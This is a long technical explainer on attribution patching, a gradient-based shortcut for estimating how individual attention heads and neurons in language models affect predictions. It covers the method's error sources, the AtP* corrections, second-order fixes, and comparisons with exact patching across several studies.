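| Detects the plural and affects the verb | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Detects the plural but doesn't affect the verb | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affects the verb but is equally active on both prompts | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Exact patching would also give zero for the last neuron. The zero for the second neuron is less certain because a gradient describes only very small changes. A larger change may move the computation out of a flat region, for instance when an attention weight starts near 0 or 1.

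The same problem can arise inside a neuron if we score it at its input. GPT-2's neurons use the GELU function, which is nearly flat at zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. If the input moves from −3 to 2, the neuron's activation rises by about 1.96. But the slope at −3 is about −0.01, so a linear estimate from the input predicts a change of −0.06. Scoring the neuron after GELU avoids this error because it uses the actual rise of 1.96, so Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the non-linearity. Exact patching gives the same result at either point.

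A metric that is nonlinear in the logits adds another error to the linear estimate. On the clean "shops" prompt, Mary's logit is 3.34 higher than John's, so Mary has 96.6% of the two names' combined probability. A patch that carried the whole difference between the prompts would change the logit difference to −3.20 and Mary's share to 3.9%, a fall of 93 percentage points. But at a logit difference of 3.34, the slope of the share is only 0.033 per logit, so the linear estimate is a fall of 22 points. Using the logit difference as the metric removes this source of error.

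Nanda recommends the logit difference when there are two possible answers and warns against using probabilities. Kramár and colleagues used the negative log probability of the correct token in their main tests, and note that the logit difference might favour AtP because it is linear in the logits.

### Adding scores within and across layers

All the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, so at a given position they share one gradient g. If two heads' outputs change by Δh₁ and Δh₂, then

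(Δh₁ + Δh₂) · g = Δh₁ · g + Δh₂ · g

An attention block's score is therefore the sum of its heads' scores. An MLP block's score is likewise the sum of its neurons' scores, and a component's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. But the true effects of two heads in one layer need not add up, because later non-linear steps can combine their outputs.

AtP also avoids missing neurons whose effects cancel out, which can happen when researchers patch whole layers first. The neuron scores come from the same three passes as the layer scores, so researchers can compute the neuron scores first and add them up afterwards.

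Scores from different layers do not sum to the effect of patching the components together, even in a linear model. Suppose component A outputs a, a later component B copies it and outputs b = a, and the metric is a + b. Between the two prompts, a changes from 1 to 1.5. Patching A changes both terms, because B copies the new value, so A's effect is 1.0. Patching B changes only the second term, so its effect is 0.5. These effects sum to 1.5 because both include the 0.5 that passes through B, but patching both components together moves the metric from 2 to 3, a change of only 1.0.

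AtP gives exactly the same two scores here as activation patching, so the double counting comes from measuring total effects, not from the approximation. DLA scores can be added across layers because each covers only the component's own direct contribution. AtP scores from the whole network can't be read as shares of a prediction that sum to 100%.

Signs also matter when combining scores over many prompt pairs. A neuron that responds to one name may raise the metric on some pairs and lower it on others. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that opposite signs can't cancel and hide an important component. But they define the true effect as the absolute value of the average, which allows cancellation. A neuron with mixed effects can therefore rank high in the estimates and low in the verification. Han and colleagues instead add up signed scores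 over a task's examples, which favours neurons that push consistently towards the correct answer.

### How much compute it saves

Nanda's 30,000-fold saving on GPT-2 XL is for attention heads. Dividing the model more finely increases the saving, because the arithmetic in AtP's last step is negligible compared with a forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, so patching every neuron in the model at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 30.7 million forward passes, while AtP would still take the equivalent of four.

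For heads, the coarse-to-fine method that Nanda mentions first patches each of the 1,200 heads at all positions together, which takes 1,200 passes, and then patches the best 20 at each position separately, which takes another 2,000. This uses about 800 times as much compute as AtP instead of 30,000 times, but it can miss a head whose effects at different positions cancel.

### Nanda's comparison on IOI

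Nanda tested the approximation on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by plotting the AtP estimate for each component against the result of the actual patch. The two agreed well for head outputs, for the queries, keys and values inside heads, and for attention weights. Splitting the head results by position made little difference, which Nanda attributes to each head acting mostly at one position. The estimates were also good for the outputs of whole attention and MLP blocks, except the first MLP block, where they were poor. They were also poor for the residual stream, although those scores still gave a rough picture of where the information travels.

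This is encouraging evidence for heads, but it comes from one small model on a task that depends mainly on attention, and Nanda judged the match from scatter plots. The test provides little evidence about neurons.

Backup heads were an odd case because, according to Nanda, they adjust their attention in a non-linear way that cancels out over a full patch but has a considerable slope along the way. AtP can therefore flag a redundant head as important when exact patching shows almost no effect. In the earlier example, removing A takes away 2.0 and B restores 1.4. If B responds in proportion to any change in A, the gradient includes the response and the estimate is the correct −0.6. If B switches on only once A has failed, the gradient doesn't include the response and the estimate is −2.0. That error may be useful to someone looking for every head that takes part in the task.

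### Why large patches go wrong

Nanda explains the pattern by the size of the change relative to the residual stream. Layer normalisation makes a given change matter more when the stream's norm is small. A single head's output is usually a small part of the stream, whereas patching the stream itself replaces all of it.

In a simple example, the stream has two numbers, a normalisation step rescales it to length 1, and the metric is the first normalised number minus the second. The receiving run has the stream (4, 0), so the metric is 1. The table compares a small patch with a complete replacement of the same length.

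| Patched stream | True change | AtP estimate | Estimate with fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.4) | −0.104 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| (0, 4) | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Lengthening or shortening the vector (4, 0) doesn't change its normalised value, so the gradient is zero in that direction. When a patch replaces (4, 0) with (0, 4), AtP's estimate therefore includes the effect of adding the new content but not of removing the old, and is half the true change. For a small patch at right angles to the stream, normalisation behaves almost like division by a constant. Nanda argues that most small patches are close to this case, because two unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

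This explains a result that surprised Nanda. The final normalisation alone made AtP inaccurate close to the last layer, where it should work nearly perfectly because the logits are almost a linear function of the residual stream.

One remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass, as in the table's last column. This gives the exact answer for the large patch because the old and new streams have the same length. Kramár and colleagues expect the remedy to help with residual stream patches, because streams from two prompts usually have similar lengths even when they point in different directions. It is unlikely to solve the problem for all components. Baroni and colleagues found that AtP became no more accurate in a GPT-2 without normalisation, which suggests that other non-linear steps also cause much of the error.

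The first MLP block poses a further difficulty. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, and Nanda thinks the first MLP block partly makes up for this by producing a second, more useful embedding for later layers to read. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so a vector halfway between those for "John" and "Mary" may not mean anything to the model. If it doesn't, the slope measured at "Mary" is a poor guide to what happens at "John".

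Nanda also guesses, from limited evidence, how well AtP works on other tasks. It should work best for components close to the metric, and where heads mainly move information between positions. It should work worse when there are many non-linear steps between the component and the metric, or when the behaviour depends on a few MLP blocks.

A linear estimate also ignores interactions. Suppose the metric is the product of q and k, and both go from 0 on the contrast prompt to 1 on the clean prompt. Inserting only one of the clean values into the contrast run leaves the product at 0, so AtP correctly gives each a score of 0, although together they produce the whole effect. If k is 1 on both prompts and only q differs, AtP gives q its full effect of 1. This supports Nanda's argument that AtP often fails where patching single components also fails, and that using a more similar pair of prompts is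 often the better remedy.

### Earlier use in pruning

Researchers used nearly the same score to make networks smaller before anyone used it to explain them. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, wanted to remove feature maps, the grids of activations that each filter in an image-recognition network produces. The ideal procedure would delete each map in turn and measure the change in the loss, the error that training minimises. One standard network, VGG-16, has 4,224 maps, and the measurement has to start again after each removal. They used a first-order Taylor approximation instead:

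score of a feature map = | average of (activation × gradient of the loss) |

This is the absolute value of the AtP estimate when the inserted activations are zeros. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, used second derivatives and left out this first-order term because training drives its average towards zero. Molchanov and colleagues argued that the term still varies from example to example, so its absolute value is informative even when its average is not. In their implementation, computing these scores was 30 times faster than computing those of Optimal Brain Damage.

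Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the score to attention heads. They removed heads in order of increasing score and could remove up to 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT, an early language model from Google, without noticeable harm. Ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone gave worse results. This comparison involved removing many heads together, so it doesn't show that the gradient predicts single removals better than measuring them. A head that seems dispensable alone may matter once others are gone.

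Pruning and AtP measure different things. If a head's output is essential but the same on every prompt, pruning gives it a high score because removing it would hurt the model's performance. AtP with a matched contrast prompt gives it a score of zero, because swapping in its output from the other prompt changes nothing.

### Scoring neurons on 46 tasks

Han and colleagues used AtP to test whether language models handle different kinds of thinking with different neurons, as the human brain does with different regions. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of matched prompts with different correct answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They scored every MLP neuron at the final position by its estimated effect on the logit difference between the two answers, and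 kept the top 0.1% for each task. This left between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model, which means each model had more than a million neurons to score. Exact patching would have needed a separate forward pass for each of them, for every prompt pair.

Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The percentage is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. To check that the neurons affect behaviour, Han and colleagues set the top neurons from one task to their contrast-prompt activations while the model performed another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from different domains.

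The ablations are good evidence that the selected groups matter, because they measure changes in behaviour on tasks that were not used to select them. They are weaker evidence about individual neurons, since each test replaces more than a thousand at once and a minority could produce most of the effect. They also would not reveal important neurons that AtP had ranked too low to select. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with between 0.05% and 5% of neurons and found the same pattern, so the result depends less on one cut-off. Scoring only the final position still leaves out neurons that affect the prediction from earlier positions, such as one that detects the plural at the word "keys".

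## Comparison with exact patching: which components the gradient misses

Nanda tested attribution patching (AtP) on one small model and relied on scatter plots. Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of AtP with exact patching and other shortcuts. They found two situations in which AtP ranks an important component far too low, and developed a modified version, AtP*, to deal with both.

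### Models, components and prompts

The comparison used four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One set of tests scored individual MLP neurons, and another scored the query, key, value and output of each attention head. Both scored every token position separately. Most tests used a single pair of prompts:

| Test | Clean prompt | Contrast prompt |
|---|---|---|
| City and country | "City: Barcelona, Country:" (Spain) | "City: Beijing, Country:" (China) |
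| IOI | "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" (Jessica) | The same, but "Ashley gave a drink to" (Michael) |
| Random text | "Her biggest worry was the festival might suffer and people might erroneously" (think) | "also think that there should be the same rules or regulations when" (it) |

The metric was the negative log probability of the clean prompt's answer. A logit difference also needs an alternative answer to compare against, and this IOI contrast prompt has no clear one, since Ashley could give the drink to either Michael or Jessica. On IOI, AtP* ranked the components about equally well with each of three metrics.

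Finding the components with the largest effects requires patching all of them. Pythia-410M has 98,304 neurons, so even on the seven-token city prompt, patching each neuron at each token takes about 688,000 forward passes. The comparison covers so few prompts mainly because exact patching takes this much computation.

### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the total number of forward passes needed to estimate all the effects and then verify the K largest. One badly misranked component can account for most of this total, so they also measured the number of passes needed to find 90% of the top K.

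Each method's summary score is the compute it needs to find the top K components, divided by the compute a perfect ranking needs, which is only K patches, and averaged over all values of K. The average is geometric and weights each K by 1/K, so the top ten components count about as much as the next ninety or so. A fixed amount of initial compute raises the score considerably, because it is large compared with the few patches needed for a small K.

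### Saturated attention

AtP is especially prone to underestimate queries and keys. A patched key changes a head's score for one position, and softmax converts the scores into attention weights. If the other scores stay the same, the weight on that position is

weight = exp(s) / (exp(s) + C) = sigmoid(s − log C)

where s is the position's score and C is the sum of the exponentials of the other scores. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends.

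Suppose the sigmoid's input is 6 on the clean prompt and −1 on the contrast prompt. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a change of −0.729. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate for a change of −7 in the input is −0.017, about 42 times too small. A head that attends almost entirely to one token on the clean prompt and elsewhere on the contrast prompt may be what a researcher is looking for, yet its key can rank low.

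The gradient can also miss an effect at the opposite end of the curve, where the attention weight is small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that a small weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is about 6 for a weight of 0.25%. The gradient at the starting point indicates little about what happens after such a rise.

Patching in the other direction, from −1 to 6, makes the gradient overestimate the effect. The slope at the start is 0.197, so the predicted change is 1.38, nearly double the true 0.729. An overestimate like this leads to only one unnecessary patch. On IOI, however, AtP* did notably worse when clean activations were patched into the contrast run, the opposite of what one might expect from this example. Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation.

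### Recomputing the attention weights

The remedy, which they call the QK fix, is to compute the softmax exactly and apply the linear approximation only to what follows. For a query at position i, one combines the contrast prompt's query with the clean prompt's keys to obtain the new attention weights a′(i, j). The score is then

query score = Σ [ a′(i, j) − a(i, j) ] × ∂m/∂a(i, j), summing over positions j

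where m is the metric and the derivatives come from the clean run. If the derivative for the saturated weight above is 3, and we ignore the other positions, ordinary AtP gives an effect of −0.05 and the QK fix gives −2.19. Values need no such correction, because a head's output is linear in them when the weights stay the same.

Keys are harder because every query from position t onwards uses the key at position t. Recomputing all the attention weights separately for each patched key would take on the order of T³ operations per head for a prompt of T tokens, or about a billion for 1,024 tokens.

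Softmax reduces this to about a million, or T², because when one score changes, the weights on all the other positions scale by the same factor. Suppose a query's weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and patching the first key reduces its weight to 0.20. The other two weights now sum to 0.80 instead of 0.20, so each becomes four times as large, 0.60 and 0.20. The new weight on the patched position is therefore enough to determine the rest. With this shortcut, correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

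On the city prompts with Pythia-12B, AtP ranked some queries and keys much too low. Patching many of them changed an attention weight substantially, as expected from saturation. The QK fix removed many of these false negatives and accounted for most of the improvement in that test.

Softmax can also hide a position's importance in a way that this fix doesn't address. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a head that attends to several positions with similar values. Lowering one position's attention score shifts attention to the others, which supply nearly the same information, so the gradient with respect to that score is nearly zero. Exactly patching that one key would also show little effect, so the low attribution is correct as an estimate of a single patch, even though the head needs at least one of these positions.

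### Near-cancellation

AtP can also fail when a component's direct effect and its indirect effects through later layers have opposite signs and nearly the same size. Suppose patching a neuron lowers the metric by 2.0 directly and later layers raise it by 1.8 in response, so the true total effect is −0.2. If the gradient overestimates the later layers' response by 11%, it gives 1.998 instead of 1.8, and the AtP estimate is −0.002, which is 100 times too small.

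The fix for this is called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value, so the layer can't respond to a patch. Every component then has one estimate per layer, and the final score combines their absolute values:

GradDrop score = Σ | AtP estimate with layer ℓ removed | / (L − 1), summing over all L layers

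The divisor is L − 1 because removing a component's own layer always gives it an estimate of zero.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, as Pythia-2.8B does, and the neuron's whole indirect effect passes through a single later layer. Removing that layer leaves an estimate of −2.0. Removing the neuron's own layer gives zero, and removing any of the other 30 leaves −0.002. The GradDrop score is (2.0 + 30 × 0.002) / 31, or about 0.066. This is 33 times the AtP score, which moves the neuron up the list, but it is still only a third of the true effect.

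GradDrop requires L extra backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if one reuses intermediate results. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, this equals 64 or 33 forward passes for the 32-layer model. The amount of extra compute doesn't depend on the number of components, so it is small compared with a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons but noticeable if one wants only the top ten.

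GradDrop could also inflate the scores of unimportant components. Kramár and colleagues argue that this should be rare. Most components' effects don't depend on most layers, so removing one layer usually leaves the estimate unchanged, and a large increase requires a lot of cancellation between paths. In their experiments, GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it the same.

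The evidence that cancellation was the cause is less complete. It comes from the three worst false negatives among neurons that GradDrop corrected on the city prompts. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a typical ratio of 0.77 for neurons with a direct effect, which implies strong cancellation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its error must have come from something other than cancellation between direct and indirect effects, perhaps cancellation between two indirect paths.

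### Searching without gradients

The alternatives to AtP all use ordinary patching but try to avoid testing every component individually. Subset sampling patches many components at once, choosing each with a small probability p, then measures their joint effect and repeats with new subsets. A component's estimated effect is the average result for subsets that contain it minus the average for subsets that don't. With p at 1% and 10,000 subsets, each component is in about 100 of them.

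The estimate works if the effects of patched components roughly add up. When pairs of components interact, a component's estimate is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. At p = 1%, interactions that sum to 2.0 add an error of 0.02. Values of p above 3% consistently did worse.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) suggests that interactions matter. It scored 96 attention heads from 5,000 random subsets, using both an additive model and one that allows interactions. The model with interactions was better at choosing which heads to keep, however many were kept. But the subsets were drawn uniformly, so a typical one left out about half the heads. Interactions matter less when a subset contains only 1% of the components.

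A second alternative divides the components into fixed random blocks, patches each block, and then tests the members of the blocks with the largest effects. Large blocks leave many irrelevant members to test, while small blocks take many passes to screen. Hierarchical search avoids this choice by repeatedly splitting each promising block into three smaller ones until it reaches single components. If only one component out of a million had any effect, the search would find it in about 38 passes. In a real model, many components have effects, and opposite effects within a block can cancel.

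### Results on single prompt pairs

All these methods needed less compute than patching components in random order, but AtP clearly outperformed them, and AtP* improved on AtP. This held for neurons on the city prompts and for attention components on IOI. AtP* needed far fewer patches to find 90% of the top components than to find all of them, so it still ranked only a small minority of them too low.

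AtP with only the QK fix sometimes looks better than full AtP* in the one-number summary, because the initial compute GradDrop requires counts against AtP*. The curves for individual values of K show that this extra compute helps AtP* find the last few important components sooner.

The random prompts are a harder test because the two texts are unrelated, so a patch may replace information about grammar, topic and position at once. AtP and AtP* were only somewhat less effective here than on the matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues see this as tentative evidence that AtP doesn't need a clean prompt with a well-defined circuit or a contrast prompt that serves as a precise control.

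That conclusion is about how well AtP predicts the results of exact patching, not about whether an unrelated contrast prompt is as informative as a matched one. Patching from unrelated text can identify anything that helps the model predict "think", including components that only register that a verb should come next. AtP can reproduce the exact-patching ranking well without separating those components from the ones a researcher cares about. The result also comes from one pair of texts, which the researchers selected because the smallest model predicted both well.

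Measurements of error size suggest that precision helps somewhat. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) varied the source of the inserted activations. For Gemma-2-2B, AtP's median error was 7.4% when the contrast prompt differed by one random token, 16.1% when the activations came from a different prompt, and 18.3% when they were zeros. A larger error does not necessarily change the ranking much, so these figures are compatible with the random-pair result.

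### Results averaged over many prompts

Two further tests averaged the effects over many pairs. One used the 120 IOI pairs with six names. The other used 100 pairs, made from ten objects of each kind, to test whether the model continues "Can you pick up" with "a" or "an". AtP still performed well, especially with the QK fix for attention components, but GradDrop helped less than it had on single pairs.

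Near-cancellation depends on the exact sizes of two opposing effects, so it tends to occur on some prompts and not others. Suppose a neuron's estimate is 0.002 on one pair because of cancellation, and 0.3 on each of nine other pairs. The average is still 0.27, so the neuron still ranks near the top. The number of extra backward passes GradDrop needs grows with the number of pairs. For a 32-layer model and 120 pairs, it needs 3,840, or about half that with reuse.

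Saturation probably persists across more prompt pairs. A head that puts nearly all its attention on a repeated name may do so whichever name it is. If so, the gradient is too small on every pair and averaging can't help. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP* for single pairs, AtP with the QK fix for attention components over many pairs, and plain AtP for neurons over many pairs.

Averaging over prompts also changes which components count as important. Some had a real effect on only one prompt, for instance because they respond to a particular name. Their average effect is small, so the benchmark doesn't count them as missed.

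### Later tests of AtP*

Zhang and colleagues found little benefit from GradDrop even on single prompts. They scored all the neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B and replaced the highest-ranked estimates with exact patching results, using a few hundred patches per layer. They measured the total remaining error as a share of the total true effect.

| Task | Error, AtP ranking | Error, AtP* ranking | Seconds per layer, AtP | Seconds per layer, AtP* |
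|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.292% | 1.286% | 2.61 | 3.46 |
| Fact completion | 1.725% | 1.721% | 1.29 | 2.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.67 | 2.62 |

GradDrop is meant to recover a few components that AtP ranks far too low, so total error is not a sensitive test of it. But in the study's main tests, verifying the components with the top AtP scores already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so GradDrop had few false negatives to recover.

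No official code exists for AtP*, so Zhang and Wang tested their own implementation on Pythia-410M. It reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, but for neurons only from 35.2% to 33.8%. The small gain for neurons is unsurprising, because they scored neurons before the non-linearity, where AtP does badly, and the QK fix applies only to attention. These results are weak evidence about AtP* itself, because their version differs from the original. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation changes region, and they list the method as needing no more compute than AtP, whereas the original repeats the backward pass for every layer.

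These studies all concern language models and fairly small components. For whole layers, Kramár and colleagues are less confident in AtP and suggest ordinary patching, with blocks or subset sampling if patching takes too long. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) supports this caution. It compared AtP with exact patching layer by layer in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, AtP predicted that changing a direction in the instruction would have the largest positive effect of all the changes tested, but the measured effect was negative.

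### Bounding the largest missed effect

AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues devised a check to estimate how large a missed effect could plausibly be. The procedure is to verify the highest-ranked components, for example the top 1,024, and then use subset sampling to find an upper limit on the effects of the rest.

1. Patch many random subsets and record the effect of each.
2. For every unverified component, compute the difference between the average effect of subsets with and without it, and the standard error of that difference.
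3. Choose a threshold θ and test, for each component, the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ.
4. Find the smallest θ at which the test rejects this hypothesis for every component at the chosen confidence level.

Suppose a component's estimated effect is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.02. For a large sample, the upper 99.9% confidence limit is 3.09 standard errors above the estimate, or about 0.09. If no other unverified component has a higher limit, 0.09 is the bound for the whole unverified set. A researcher can compare this bound with the verified effects to judge whether an effect that size would matter. Quadrupling the number of subsets roughly halves the standard errors, which tightens the bound.

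In one test where AtP* had missed a fairly large effect, the bound fell to about the size of that effect reasonably early. In a test over many prompt pairs with no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as the researchers added samples. The check saves much more compute with many prompt pairs, because each subset can use a different pair, whereas exact verification repeats every patch on all of them. It took substantially less compute than verifying the 1,024 components.

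The guarantee assumes that effects are additive, as subset sampling does, and that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed. The researchers found the distributions acceptable on inspection but note that a bootstrap test, which makes fewer assumptions, may be more reliable. Even at p = 1%, each subset in the Pythia-410M city example would contain about 6,900 neurons. A component whose effect disappears when thousands of others change at once could therefore exceed the bound.

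## Measuring and correcting the gradient's error

Kramár and colleagues' fixes address two specific causes of error in attribution patching (AtP): saturated attention and cancellation between paths. Zhang and Wang looked for a correction that works whatever the cause. AtP keeps only the first term of a Taylor series, so they calculated the next term, which measures how much the gradient changes with the activation. The size of that term also indicates how much to trust the original estimate.

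### The second-order term

Let a be a component's activation in the run that receives the patch, and δ the change that the patch makes to it. If m is the metric, then

exact effect = g · δ + ½ δ · Hδ + remainder

Here g is the gradient of m at a, so g · δ is the AtP estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of m's second derivatives. In the earlier example with the metric z², the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25, the amount that AtP missed. For most functions, the expansion also has a remainder that shrinks with the cube of δ, so halving δ makes the remainder about eight times smaller.

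A head's output in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so its Hessian has 589,824. But the formula needs only Hδ, a Hessian-vector product (HVP), and one extra backward pass is enough to compute it:

1. Run a backward pass from m to obtain g, and keep a record of the calculation so that the software can differentiate g in turn.
2. Multiply g by δ entry by entry and add up the products to get a single number.
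3. Run a second backward pass from that number, treating δ as a constant. The resulting gradient with respect to a is Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it and add it to the AtP estimate.

Suppose again that the metric is the product of q and k, and both go from 0 to 1. The gradient at the start is zero, so AtP gives 0. Step 2 gives q + k, whose gradient is (1, 1). Its dot product with δ is 2, and half of that is 1, which is the full effect.

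This is correct if q and k belong to the same component. If they belong to two components, patching either one alone changes nothing, but the same HVP would credit each with 0.5. Estimating the effects of single patches therefore requires a separate HVP for each component, with the changes to all the others set to zero. When Zhang and colleagues included all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B in one calculation for IOI, a head's interactions with the others were typically 77 times as large as its own curvature.

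### Where the curvature comes from

An MLP neuron applies a non-linear function f to its input z, and later layers turn the resulting activation into the metric. If we score the neuron at its input, the chain rule divides the curvature into two parts. With m′ and m″ for the metric's derivatives with respect to the activation,

second derivative with respect to z = m″ × f′(z)² + m′ × f″(z)

The m″ term is the curvature of the later layers, and the f″ term is the neuron's own curvature scaled by the later layers' gradient. Zhang and Wang compared the whole second derivative with f″(z) alone in three model families. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with f″(z) gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. They conclude that most of AtP's error comes from how the later layers respond rather than from the non-linearity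 at the component.

An attention head adds its output directly to the residual stream, so any curvature must arise in later layers. For neurons, the study's other results suggest that most of the error comes from the neuron's own non-linearity. Comparing the whole curvature with f″(z) leaves out the factor m′, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes. Scoring neurons after the non-linearity is a better test, because it removes the neuron's own curvature and leaves the later layers unchanged. Moving the scoring point from the neuron's input to after the non-linearity reduced the median error from 35.2% to 4.3% on Pythia-410M and from 35.4% to 6.2% on Pythia-2.8B.

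Much of the error at a neuron's input therefore comes from its own non-linearity. An HVP reduced this error from 35.2% to 11.7%, but scoring after the non-linearity is more accurate, with a median error of 4.3%, and needs no extra pass. Adding an HVP there lowered the median error only to 4.0%.

Layer normalisation may also cause error, and Nanda blamed it for AtP's poor results on the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues tested this with their normalisation-free GPT-2 small, using 480 IOI prompts and patching the residual stream before each layer. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and compared the total with that of their fine-tuned control model. AtP was very slightly worse without normalisation, with an average improvement of −0.026, but the standard deviation across layers was 0.082.

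The test covers only the residual stream, where patches are large, on one task in one small model, so normalisation could still cause errors for individual heads. Zhang and Wang found that an HVP lowered the median error for the residual stream in the ordinary GPT-2 small from 42.1% to 14.2%, so the second-order term captures much of that error, whichever steps cause it.

### Splitting a large change into steps

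The saturated attention weight from the discussion of AtP* shows the limits of a single correction. When the sigmoid's input moves from 6 to −1 (δ = −7), the weight falls by 0.729. At 6, the sigmoid's slope is 0.00247 and its second derivative is −0.00245.

AtP estimate = −7 × 0.00247 = −0.017

second-order term = ½ × 49 × (−0.00245) = −0.060

corrected estimate = −0.077

The correction has the right sign, but the corrected estimate is only about a tenth of the true effect because both derivatives are taken in the flat region around 6. In the opposite direction, from −1 to 6, the correction makes the estimate worse. AtP predicts a rise of 1.38 and the second-order term adds 2.23, giving a total of 3.60, which is five times the true effect.

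Zhang and Wang therefore split a large patch into K equal steps and apply the second-order formula at the start of each. With five steps, the starting points are 6, 4.6, 3.2, 1.8 and 0.4, so the calculation includes the steep part of the curve. The upper limit on the error falls with the square of K, so doubling the number of steps divides that limit by four.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, follows the same path without second derivatives. It averages the gradient at several points between a and a + δ and multiplies the average by δ. The result approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. The version that scores single components moves only one component along the path at a time, so S points take S backward passes for each component.

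The table applies these methods to the sigmoid in both directions. Integrated gradients uses the midpoints of ten equal steps.

| Method | Backward passes | From 6 to −1 | From −1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP | 1 | −0.017 | 1.376 |
| HVP, one step | 2 | −0.077 | 3.602 |
| HVP, five steps | 10 | −0.755 | 0.762 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 10 | −0.731 | 0.731 |
| Exact value | 0 | −0.729 | 0.729 |

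The QK fix in AtP* avoids the problem for attention weights by computing the softmax exactly, but the step-by-step methods apply to any smooth non-linearity.

### Tests on attention heads

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They swapped the names between the two prompts for IOI and replaced the prompt's third token with a random one for factual completion. They measured effects on the log probability of the correct next token. Their main measure of error is the average absolute error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

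| Model and task | AtP | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | Not run |

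On IOI, five steps removed 80% to 84% of the error in three of the four models. In the fourth, Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, and five steps made it only slightly lower than AtP's. The single step overshot in the same way as in the sigmoid that moves from −1 to 6. On factual completion, every method left most of the error.

Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M the reported error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. Step size therefore can't easily explain all of the remaining error. Some of it may come from limited numerical precision or from differences in how the study applied the exact and estimated patches.

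The results look much better when measured by the median error over all heads and prompts. On factual prompts, a single HVP reduced Gemma-2-2B's median error from 7.4% to 0.8%. But the median mostly reflects the many heads with small effects, and the error for the five most important heads was still 43%. A more natural change of prompt gave intermediate results. When the subject changed from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum, for example, an HVP lowered the average absolute error by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

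The choice of measure also matters for GIM, a method that alters how gradients pass backwards through softmax. On Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But for the five most important heads, its error was larger than AtP's in 12 of 13 model-task combinations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error rose from 18.07% to 54.71%. GIM also identified fewer of the top heads. For factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, its top five included 24% of the true top five, compared with 46% for AtP. Zhang and Wang note that GIM's designers aimed to find faithful circuits, not to estimate the effects of single heads, so this test doesn't show that GIM fails at that purpose.

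### Flagging doubtful estimates

Dividing the second-order term by the AtP estimate gives a reliability score:

reliability score = | ½ δ · Hδ | / | g · δ |

Despite its name, the score is high when the estimate is unreliable. A score of 0.1 means that the next term would change the estimate by 10%. At 1, the next term would either double the estimate or cancel it. The score doesn't reliably measure the size of the actual error, however. For the sigmoid whose input moves from 6 to −1, the score is 3.5, but the actual error is 41 times the estimate.

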